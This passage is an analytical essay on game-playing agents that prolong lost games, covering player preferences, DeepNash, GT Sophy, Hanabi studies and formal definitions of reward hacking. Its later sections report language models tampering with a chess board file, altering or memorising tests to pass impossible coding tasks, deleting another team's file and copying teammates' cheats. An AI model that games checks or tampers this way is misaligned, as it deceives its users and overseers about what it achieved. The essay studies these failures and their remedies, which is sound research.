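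An agent may play on in a lost position because it overestimates its chance of winning. In that case, the designer should improve the estimate before trying to make the agent more considerate. Strong programs make this error less often, but an estimate learned from self-play may not predict whether a particular human would win, and the human's complaint about a prolonged game depends on that.

### Who wants the game to end

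Some players complain that the computer gives up too soon. In the forum thread *AI too sensitive. They resign way too early. Please fix*, one player describes a match in Age of Empires II, a strategy game in which each side builds a town and an army. The player had fought off at least eight waves of attackers and had finally broken into the computer's town when the computer resigned, even though the player had twice entered a chat command meant to stop computer players from resigning. After an hour or two of preparation, the player found the ending an anti-climax.

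Later in the same thread, the player said they sometimes want to keep playing for 30 to 90 minutes after a game is decided. They wall off some land, leave the computer there and watch it try to come back. They are disappointed that it often wastes its resources on soldiers, one at a time, instead of rebuilding its economy. This player wants a losing machine to make a real attempt at recovery, and merely lasting longer would not satisfy them.

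Chess players disagree about late resignations too. Kaehler, who admits to playing on in lost positions online, gives two emotional reasons for doing so besides the hope of an escape. Players put off losing because it hurts, and they may want to make a rude opponent suffer. Of the three reasons, only the chance of an escape can justify a program playing on.

Readers who commented on winning against such players were divided. One was happy to play to the end and used the extra moves to look for the quickest win. Long games annoyed this reader only when they made them miss a meal before the next round. Another called playing on in a lost position bad manners and described opponents in club matches who did it because they knew the visiting team had a long drive home. A third thought the opponent has no say in when a player resigns. Several made exceptions for fast games, in which a player with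 little time left may well blunder.

These anecdotes show that people want different things from a losing opponent, but we can't use them to estimate how common each view is. People who are content with their opponents have less reason to post, and the chess players were mostly discussing human opponents. Game records, such as the Lichess positions that Dziwniel and Lu used, show how often the losing side resigned, but not whether the winner was glad.

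The conduct rules of large sites are better evidence of what many players object to. Chess.com's *Community Policy*, last updated in March 2026, forbids members to make opponents wait unnecessarily or to disconnect without resigning when they have lost, but it doesn't require anyone to resign. The site also restricts players who resign very early in several games in a row. Its help page *Why am I temporarily restricted from playing Live Chess?* explains that these early resignations are unfair to people waiting for a proper game.

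### What it costs to leave

Another Chess.com help page, *What is Stalling?*, defines stalling as letting the clock run out, or taking very long between moves, once a player realises they cannot win. It mentions pointless moves, but only as part of playing very slowly. According to Lichess' *Frequently Asked Questions*, players who often leave games get temporary bans that grow longer, and may eventually lose their accounts. KGS's *Escaper FAQ* calls someone who leaves a lost game of Go instead of resigning an "escaper", and says every Go server has them. None of these pages gives figures for how common the behaviour is.

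The rules quoted here are mainly about making the opponent wait. A program that answers instantly with legal moves would break none of them, however long it prolonged a lost game. The human would still have to play the extra moves, and at ten seconds each, the 45 extra moves of the slow line would take seven and a half minutes.

Anecdotes from players show why a winner may feel trapped. In *Deliberately letting the time run out in a game*, PadreSven describes having a forced checkmate in two moves and waiting 24 hours for the opponent's clock to run out. In the Board Game Arena thread *Prolonging losing game to make opponent run out of time*, a player reports that an opponent left a card game one click before the end and played other games for the ten days that remained on the clock. Posters in the thread also discuss players who use delaying moves to win on time, which one poster calls "highly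 unethical, but legal".

In each case, leaving would have meant giving up a nearly complete win. On Lichess, a winner who often walked away would also risk a ban. Someone playing against a program at home can usually close the game and miss only the final screen. The Age of Empires player could also leave at any time, but their problem was that they couldn't keep the computer in the game.

### Four opponents

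The table applies the last three premises to four kinds of opponent. It assumes the position is lost and the agent's estimate shows it. The answers follow from what each kind of opponent is trying to do, so individuals may differ.

| Opponent | Wants the game to end? | Can leave at no cost? | Is sparing their time the agent's job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual player | Depends on the person | Yes at home, no in a rated game | Yes, if they want to stop |
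| Learner practising how to finish a won game | Not before finishing it | Yes | No, the agent is there to resist |
| Tournament rival | Usually | No | Only if there is no real chance left |
| Researcher measuring strength | Once the result is certain | Yes | Only if the measurement stays accurate |

The complaint that a losing machine drags out the game is strongest for a casual player who wants to stop but is playing a rated game. At home, the same player can quit. A learner wants the machine to play on, because its resignation would end the exercise. But the longest defence isn't always the most useful, since a machine that gives away its queen to last one more move makes the exercise easier.

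A tournament opponent has the most to lose by leaving, but has also agreed to rules that let the other side play on. Resigning too early also affects other competitors, because it gives the opponent points that could change the standings. The agent should play on while it has a real chance of avoiding defeat and resign once it has none, since further moves would only tire the opponent before the next round.

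A researcher can stop the program at any time, so the complaint hardly applies. They care more that every game counts. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposes the cooperative card game Hanabi as a test for AI, reports that people online often abandon games once a perfect score is out of reach, which biases the data on how well people play. An agent that resigns games it could still save would similarly distort measurements of its own strength. A researcher measuring how an agent normally plays might also object if it changed its play for their convenience.

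A designer who doesn't know which kind of opponent the agent will face could let the opponent choose instead of trying to predict what they want. The Age of Empires player suggested a setting for how readily the computer resigns, or a message that asks the human before it does. A chess program could likewise offer to resign and play on if the human declines.

### DeepNash's repeated threats

Some designers have changed an agent after seeing how people experienced its play. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a DeepMind agent that learned Stratego entirely through self-play. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against expert players on the website Gravon, but its designers considered one of its tactics "annoying for human opponents". It would move a piece back and forth between two squares,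 threatening a weaker enemy piece each time. Stratego's rules allow this up to a limit, although it can count as unsporting behaviour.

DeepNash was not delaying defeat when it did this. It drew some games it could have won, so the habit was bad for the agent as well as irritating for the human. The designers removed it by making two changes to how the agent used its network during play, without retraining the network or changing its reward.

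One change limits pointless threats. DeepNash can threaten a piece by moving back and forth three times. After that, if the same two pieces are still in the same two-by-two area, it can make only one more threatening move. If the enemy piece retreats as before, DeepNash can't immediately threaten it again unless its network offers no other move. The limit applies only to DeepNash, so the human can still threaten repeatedly within the ordinary rules.

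The designers call the other change eagerness. The network receives a number r, which rises from 0 to 1 as the draw limit of 200 moves without an attack approaches and returns to 0 after every attack. In games against people, the designers replaced r with

r′ = 1 − (1 − r)²

After 100 quiet moves, for example, r is 0.5 but the network receives 0.75, as if 150 moves had passed. A winning agent that has learned to attack before time runs out will therefore attack sooner.

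Eagerness could have the opposite effect on a losing agent. The altered number makes a draw look closer than it is, so the agent might stall when it should take the gamble. Perolat and colleagues don't test this, and they give no figures for how much either change reduced the repetition.

Human opponents also had a reason to prolong games against DeepNash. Its network gave small probabilities to some obvious blunders, and a person who knew this could avoid attacks and make waiting moves until one occurred. An agent with a 0.1% chance of a fatal blunder on each move has a 63% chance of making at least one in 1,000 moves, so prolonging the game was good play, though tedious. The designers responded by making DeepNash more reliable, having it drop any move with a probability below 3%.

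### Racing manners in Gran Turismo

DeepNash's designers could describe the annoying moves precisely enough to prevent them. Sportsmanship was harder to define for Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy), an agent that Sony AI trained to race against people in the video game *Gran Turismo Sport*. A race has a fixed length, so a losing driver can't delay the end, but can still spoil the race for others by blocking or crashing into them.

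In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) rewarded their agent for progress along the track and penalised it for leaving the track, hitting walls and, on two of the three tracks, letting its tyres slip. With these rewards and penalties alone, the agent learned to follow a fast opponent at a safe distance and collect its progress reward instead of risking a crash to overtake. The designers therefore added a reward for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal penalty for losing ground, so that the agent couldn't earn extra reward by repeatedly dropping back and passing again.

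Human judges called stewards decide whether a collision deserves a penalty. Some contact is acceptable, the rules are ambiguous, and the stewards consider the context, including what happens to the cars afterwards. The agent received only a signal from the game that two cars had touched, with no information about who was to blame.

Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes the designers' attempt to put these judgements into the reward. They first penalised every collision, whoever caused it, and the agent became too cautious, braking or giving way when other cars came near. To make the effect clearer, they trained another agent with very large penalties. It pulled over, waited for everyone else to pass, and then drove alone.

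The designers next tried to penalise only collisions that the agent had caused. They considered training a program to assign blame, but too few collisions had a steward's verdict for it to learn from. (Data on when people resign is much easier to get, since Allie could learn from millions of recorded games.) They instead wrote rules by hand, using the few verdicts they had and their conversations with stewards. Under every version of the rules, the agent found ways to hit opponents without a penalty. About a week before a public race in July 2021, expert testers reported that it was pushing cars out of the way and blocking so aggressively that it would be disqualified.

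The final reward combined three penalties:

- A small penalty applied to every collision, regardless of fault, which closed the loopholes.
- A penalty for hitting a car from behind grew with the square of the difference in speed, so twice the difference cost four times as much.
- On the fastest track, Sarthe, the agent received an extra penalty for collisions that were probably its fault, such as hitting the side of another car on a straight.

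The solution depended on the agent's training opponents as well as its reward. Penalising every collision had made earlier agents timid, but it no longer did so once the agent could drive close to other cars safely. Agents that trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions, while those that trained against aggressive opponents learned to keep away from other cars and became uncompetitive. Training against copies of GT Sophy was not enough either, because a person may brake slightly earlier than a copy would, and an agent that doesn't expect this can hit their car.

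People also chose which version of the agent would race. After automated tests had narrowed the candidates, a committee reviewed the results and videos and picked agents that seemed both competitive and well behaved. Test drivers then raced against the finalists, and their opinions influenced the decision. For the crowded start at Sarthe in the second race, the designers used an agent that the test drivers found acceptable, then switched to a slightly more competitive one after 2,100 metres.

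GT Sophy's team lost the July race 86–70 and won the October rematch 104–52. Its driving etiquette was acceptable but not perfect. At Sarthe in the rematch, it received two penalties for excessive contact, while the human team received one penalty and two warnings. When Wurman and colleagues removed parts of the collision penalties, the agents became noticeably more aggressive, and the stewards and test drivers judged them much too unsporting.

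Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) describes how the agent then became a product. It was available in *Gran Turismo 7* for a limited time in February 2023 and became a permanent feature that November, with more than 340 cars on nine tracks. A version released in March 2025 let players choose the track, adjust the cars, and set how quickly tyres wear and fuel runs out. Sony AI also trained it for better sportsmanship, to make races enjoyable for beginners as well as experts. Version 3.0 followed in December 2025 as part of a paid expansion that includes 24-hour races.

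The move to ordinary players changed how the agent drove. Peter Wurman, who led the original project, told Digital Trends that GT Sophy used to put two tyres on the grass when this was faster. The rules allowed it, but the game's developer wanted the agent to set a good example, so the designers encouraged it to stay between the lines. Wurman hoped that people would enjoy racing against it. Sony AI's account includes no survey of whether they do.

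Later research has tried to make such adjustments easier. Sony AI describes a 2025 project in which language models wrote reward code from a short description of how a car should drive, and the resulting agents were competitive with GT Sophy. Another method lets users change a trained agent's style, for example to make it drive more cautiously, with as few as 100 laps of new data, while an earlier method needed 80,000. A designer could use similar methods to adapt a losing agent to different opponents, but would still have to find out what those opponents want.

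### Scores and liking in Hanabi

A 2021 experiment at MIT Lincoln Laboratory found that people did not simply prefer the agents that got them the best results, which suggests that designers cannot rely on the score to predict what people will like. The experiment used Hanabi, a game in which players work together to stack cards in order. Players can see their partner's cards but not their own, and may communicate only through a limited number of hints.

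In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games with each of two programs. SmartBot follows hand-written rules based on human conventions. Other-Play was trained by reinforcement learning, using a method designed to help it cooperate with partners it hadn't trained with. Participants didn't know which program they were playing with, and the researchers balanced the order so that it wouldn't favour either program. They expected Other-Play to score higher and be more popular.

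Scores did not differ significantly, but participants clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and found it more reliable. Their ratings of how well the team had played correlated only weakly with the actual score (about 0.28), so the score accounted for roughly 8% of the variation in the ratings. This was despite a $50 prize for the highest-scoring participant.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory reported that one participant got a headache from the stress of watching Other-Play make what seemed to be bad moves. Another thought that SmartBot was dumb but workable, while Other-Play knew the rules but didn't behave like part of a team. Most participants considered themselves experts, and those who did gave up on Other-Play more often.

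*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested eight programs with 241 people, because a study of two programs can't show whether people dislike learned agents in general. The final score again only weakly predicted which partners people liked. Better predictors included how varied a program's actions were, how well it worked with other programs, and how often it made plainly good or bad moves. Discarding a card that the player already knows is playable, for example, is plainly bad. The researchers concluded that training should reward good results and also discourage moves that people perceive as irrational.

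Pointless checks in a lost chess position may also look irrational, but both studies were about teammates. A strange move can ruin the human's result if a partner makes it, but may help the human win if an opponent does. MIT Lincoln Laboratory cites an AlphaGo move that commentators took for a mistake and later called genius, and suggests that people would be less likely to celebrate such a move from a partner. The Hanabi results are a reason not to use the score as a measure of what people like, but they don't show that people dislike an opponent who delays defeat.

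In a comparable experiment with human opponents, researchers could give participants a button that ends a decided game and counts it as a win. Some participants would face an agent that delays defeat, and others an agent of equal strength that gambles. The researchers could measure how often people pressed the button and how many moves they chose to play first. They could also tell some participants to practise finishing games and others to win as many as they can in an hour, which would show how much these choices depend on the participants' goals.

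## Specification mismatch: when the written objective omits what people wanted

An experiment like this could tell a designer what opponents want, but the agent would still act on its written objective. A specification mismatch is a difference between what the written objective rewards and what the people concerned wanted. Agents that delay defeat can show three kinds of mismatch, which differ in who is disappointed:

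- An accidental effect of a technical setting. A designer lowers the discount factor γ to make learning easier, and the agent then stalls when it should gamble. The designer wanted wins, so the reward fails the person who wrote it.
- A faithful result of a deliberate choice. A designer who rewards slow defeats, as Cohen-Solal did with the depth heuristic, gets an agent that loses slowly. If the opponent dislikes this, the disagreement is between two people.
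- An interest that the objective never mentions. With γ = 1 and only the result as reward, the agent may still waste the opponent's time out of habit, and the designer may have no complaint at all.

One agent can belong under more than one heading, because its designer may have intended only part of its behaviour. Cohen-Solal wanted long resistance, but the additive version can make an agent turn down a one-in-three chance of winning in order to resist longer, which Cohen-Solal presumably did not want.

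The fix depends on why the agent delays defeat. If the delay is an accident of discounting, the designer can remove it by setting γ to 1. That change won't help an opponent whose time was never included in the objective. If the designer chose the delay deliberately, it can't be fixed until someone persuades the designer to want something else.

### Whether delaying defeat is reward hacking

People usually call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high reward in a way that its designer did not intend. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare a proxy reward, which the agent trains on, with a true reward, which measures what people want. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of a policy π under the proxy and J₂(π) for its expected return under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are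 policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

So the pair is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

The definition assumes that both rewards have the same discount factor. To include discounting, we can set γ to 1 and make the reward for a game that ends at move n +0.99ⁿ for a win and −0.99ⁿ for a loss. The table applies this to the agent with three bad choices, assuming the gamble wins 10% of the time. Higher numbers are better for the party whose reward is shown.

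| What counts | Quick line | Slow line | Gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted result, γ = 0.99 | −0.951 | −0.605 | −0.761 |
| Result alone (the designer's wish to win) | −1 | −1 | −0.8 |
| Moves still to play, for an opponent who wants to stop | −5 | −50 | −5 |
| Result for an opponent who wants to win | +1 | +1 | +0.8 |

Two rows are hackable if they rank some pair of choices in opposite orders. The discounted result ranks the slow line above the gamble, and the designer's wish does the reverse. Training that moves the agent from the gamble to the slow line raises its reward and cuts its chance of winning from 10% to zero. By this definition, stalling because of a discount factor is reward hacking. At γ = 1 the first two rows are identical, so they are not hackable.

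The answer changes when the true reward is the opponent's wish for a good game. An opponent who wants to stop prefers the quick line to the slow one, but the discounted result ranks the slow line higher, so the pair is again hackable. The result alone never reverses this opponent's preferences among these three choices, because it ranks the gamble first, which suits them, and scores the quick and slow lines equally. An agent that wastes 45 moves out of habit is therefore not reward hacking, although the opponent loses just as much time.

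An opponent who mainly wants to win has a goal directly opposed to the agent's, because each gain in the agent's chances is a loss in theirs. If that made the agent a reward hacker, all competitive play would be reward hacking. Applying the definition can reveal a conflict between two objectives, but someone still has to decide whose wishes count as the true reward.

This definition is also very strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may choose its moves at random with any probabilities, two rewards are always hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. For example, a policy that takes the slow line nine times in ten and otherwise gambles has an expected result of −0.98, slightly better than the −1 of the quick line, but it keeps the opponent playing for 45.5 moves on average instead of 5. The result and the opponent's wish to stop are therefore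 hackable, even though always gambling, the best policy for the result, suits both. The researchers accept this strictness because training often stops at a policy that is not the best one, and nobody can predict which policies it will pass through.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, gives a later definition that compares only the best policy for the proxy with a reference policy, such as typical human behaviour. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the reference policy, and it is hackable if its best policy earns less true reward than the reference policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as the less strict of the two definitions.

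On this account, whether the discounted agent is reward hacking depends on where in the game the comparison with a person starts. If it starts from the losing position, the agent is reward hacking, because it wins no games while a person who gambles half the time wins 5%. But the same agent may well win more games than a typical person when both play from the first move, in which case it is not reward hacking.

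### A boat that never finished the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example of reward hacking in a game, although it doesn't involve defeat. An agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing and used it as the reward.

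The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players. This is an example of Knox and Stone's positive circuits problem.

The boat failed its designers in the same way that a discounted agent fails a designer who wants wins. If OpenAI had wanted only a high score, the same laps would have been a success, as slow losses are for a designer who asked for them. The case has no parallel to the opponent's lost time, because the main complaint came from the designers. They could see that something was wrong from one video, whereas a designer who checks whether an agent wins may never see the 45 extra moves as a fault.

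### The opponent's time as a side effect

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, separate reward hacking from negative side effects. In reward hacking, an easy solution satisfies the letter of the objective but defeats its purpose. A negative side effect is damage to something the objective leaves out. In their example, a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. The robot still does its job, but the reward doesn't account for the vase.

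An objective that measures only the result leaves out the opponent's wasted evening. Amodei and colleagues write that an agent with such an objective may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage in its task. With a discount factor of γ = 0.999, a losing agent gains very little by delaying defeat, but enough that it always chooses the slower line.

Penalising each kind of damage separately is hopeless when there are many kinds, so the paper considers a general penalty for changing the environment. In a game this would backfire, because a penalty for distance from some earlier state gives the agent a reason to resist change from any source, including the actions of others. A losing chess program could keep this penalty low by moving its king back and forth while obstructing the opponent's attack. The opponent loses time, and a program can waste a lot of it while hardly changing the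 board.

Amodei and colleagues think the real aim is to avoid harming other people's interests, and they note that an agent need not avoid a side effect that everyone likes. Hardly anyone wants a broken vase, but some opponents want the 45 extra moves and others don't.

### A hand-made reward in Connect Four

More recently, in October 2026, Luan, Xin and colleagues, in *LocusRL*, reported an audit of move rewards for Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four. One reward was a hand-written rule that gives +1 for a move that wins immediately, +0.6 or +0.8 for creating threats, +0.3 for a necessary block, and a negative score for missing a win or allowing one.

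The researchers trained agents on the result alone, on the result plus this rule, and on the result plus the rule with its sign reversed. They trained each version three times, for 20,000 games per run, and each trained agent then played 60 games against a fixed set of opponents. The agents trained on the result alone won 57.2% of their games, those with the rule won 46.7%, and those with the reversed rule won 2.8%. Agents clearly learn from such a reward, but the sensible-looking rule didn't help them. It is uncertain whether the rule hurt them, because it made no difference in one of the three pairs of runs.

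The reversed rule in effect rewards an agent for keeping the game going. An agent that takes a win gets +1 for the result and −1 for the move, a total of 0. Passing up the win gives it at least 0.8, and it may be able to do the same on its next turn. Agents under this rule produced about 11 training samples per game, compared with about 7 for the others, which suggests that their games were much longer.

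The original rule also had a fault in lost positions. It credited a move as a block whenever it filled a column where the opponent threatened to win, even if the opponent could still win immediately elsewhere. Luan and colleagues checked every reply to each of 9,954 recorded moves. They found 471 moves made from positions where every move loses to the next reply, and the rule had credited 149 of these as necessary blocks. They counted these forced losses separately from 3,444 avoidable mistakes. A language model that had scored the same moves did not do much better, giving positive scores to 52 of the forced losses and 556 of the mistakes.

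When a loss is forced, penalising the agent can't teach it to play better, because no better move exists. Crediting a block rewards the agent for a defence that can't prevent the loss. But the audit checks only one reply ahead, so it would not detect that the slow line is a forced loss until the very end.

### Language models with tasks they cannot win

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check automatically, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. This allows the same mismatch. Ward (2026) reports in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that Palisade Research tested for it by telling models to win at chess against Stockfish, which they could not beat. Unlike the agent with three bad choices, the models could tamper with the game. OpenAI's o3 won no game normally and tampered in 88% of its runs, in one case by editing the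 file that stored the board. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried something similar in 36% of 123 runs.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. They changed the tests in existing problems to contradict the written description, for example by expecting 5 where the correct answer is 4. They told the models to follow the description and not to touch the tests, so any model that passed had cheated. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one set drawn from real software projects.

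In a harder version, where the tests also contradicted one another, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time. When the researchers let models stop and flag the task for a human, GPT-5's rate fell to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. This option resembles a resign button, which a game-playing agent trained on results has no reason to use. Some language models, however, will stop when told that they may.

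There is also evidence that the training itself is partly responsible. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested models in eight settings. In one, a model has to summarise several articles, but one file is empty and the checking program tests only the format of the answers. The model games the task if it invents a summary for the empty file. The researchers also compared four pairs of openly available models, before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the trained model exploited the tasks more often, by 32% to 170%. Some of this increase may reflect skill, because the untrained models had more trouble getting far enough in the complicated tasks to cheat.

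### Whether stronger models do it less

A stronger model might understand its instructions better, or it might find more loopholes. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 large programming tasks. The agents could see tests of individual features, such as sorting or joining database tables, but not the tests that used those features together. All the agents scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, and all scored lower on the hidden ones. The gap was smaller for stronger agents and larger for bigger tasks.

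One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. An agent can also show a gap without cheating, for example if it tries to build a database but fails to make the parts work together.

The newest cheating rates differ widely between models. Gray Swan, a safety company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan gives 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The task description didn't mention that team, which puts it in much the same position as the opponent in a game.

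A very capable model can therefore have a low rate, at least on this test. *EvilGenie* (2025), another coding benchmark, found that cheating declined as Anthropic's reasoning models became more capable, but it does not rule out that the cheating had only moved to harder tasks. Low rates may also depend on the agent working alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and found that agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The mismatch persists in current systems, but how often it leads to cheating depends heavily on the model and the situation.

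### Adding the opponent's interests to the reward

The most direct remedy is to put the missing interests into the objective. In a zero-sum game, it matters a great deal which interests these are. Let R be the agent's result, so that the opponent's result is −R. If the designer gives the agent its own result plus w times the opponent's, the total is

R + w(−R) = (1 − w)R

At γ = 1 with no other rewards, giving the opponent's result any weight w below 1 doesn't change the agent's best moves, so it treats the opponent no better than before. At w = 1 the agent is indifferent to who wins, and above 1 it tries to lose. The designer has to account for the opponent's time but not their wish to win, and then choose a penalty per move. That penalty can make the agent give up games it might have saved.

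*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) surveys methods that limit side effects without assigning them a penalty weight. Some give the agent a slack, the most it may lose on its main objective in order to reduce side effects. With a slack of zero, a losing agent would take the gamble if it had any chance of winning, and would otherwise choose the quick line over the slow one. With a slack of 0.02 in its expected result, it could give up one percentage point of winning chance to spare the opponent's time. A designer who wants long resistance would break ties the other way, in favor of the slow line. Preferring the quick line would be wrong for the learner, and the method needs value estimates accurate enough to distinguish a small chance of winning from none.

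### Learning what people want

A designer who can't write down what people want can ask them to judge the agent's behaviour. *Parenting* (2019) describes a simulated gardener that has to water dry plants but can also step into a bucket that makes the whole garden look watered. A reward that counts green squares would attract the gardener to the bucket, but a person comparing short clips would never prefer the one with the bucket. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might also have stopped the boat from circling.

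Stalling is harder to judge from a clip. Five seconds of a lost chess game show legal, perhaps sensible moves. To recognize stalling, a judge would have to know that the position is lost and that the game will go on for another 45 moves. The judge is also usually not the opponent, so a judge who likes to see a program fight to the end would teach it to do that even against people who don't like it.

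The learned reward is itself a proxy. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that learns from many racing games that leaving the road carries little penalty, then applies this where leaving the road is dangerous. Skalse and colleagues suggest that learned rewards are perhaps best used to help train a policy, not as a specification to optimise, although they note that their strict definition weakens this conclusion.

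Inverse reward design treats the reward the designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes the method as treating the given reward as incomplete, and says it avoids side effects to some degree. The agent assumes that the reward led to good behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind, and becomes cautious when a new situation involves something those situations did not test.

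Such caution would be reasonable for an agent trained through self-play. No person's time was at stake in those games, so the reward of +1 or −1 is no evidence that a person's time is worthless. But caution could mean either ending the game quickly or playing on, so the agent would have to ask the person or learn from how they react.

### Rules outside the reward

A designer can also leave the reward unchanged and restrict what the agent does, as DeepNash's designers did with its repeated threats. Such restrictions work only against behaviour that someone has noticed and can describe.

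Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told language models not to use the particular exploit in each setting, and every model cheated less except one whose rate was already low. They point out, however, that a developer would rarely know all the exploits in advance. Zhong and colleagues almost eliminated successful cheating by hiding the tests, but the models then did worse on ordinary tasks. Letting models read but not change the tests preserved their honest performance but stopped only some of the cheating.

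A rule against stalling has a similar problem. A limit on repeated moves would stop a program from shuffling its king, but the program could still play 45 different moves on the slow line. A resignation threshold covers every way of prolonging the game if the value estimate is reliable.

### Where the comparison with language models stops

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that the models in its tests showed awareness that users did not want them to cheat, and disavowed cheating when asked. An agent can learn to delay defeat without any information about what its opponent wants. It also doesn't have to deceive anyone, since the opponent sees every move. The moves are all legal, unlike editing the file that stores the board. Stalling is therefore not evidence that an agent would lie or tamper with its tests.

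Coding agents and game-playing agents also differ in what people want from them. Someone who asks a coding agent for a working program wants the agent to succeed, so once it understands the request, the two have little left to disagree about. An opponent in a game wants the agent to lose, and usually wants it to make winning difficult. Even an agent that understood the opponent perfectly would have to refuse part of what they want, and its designer would have to decide which part.
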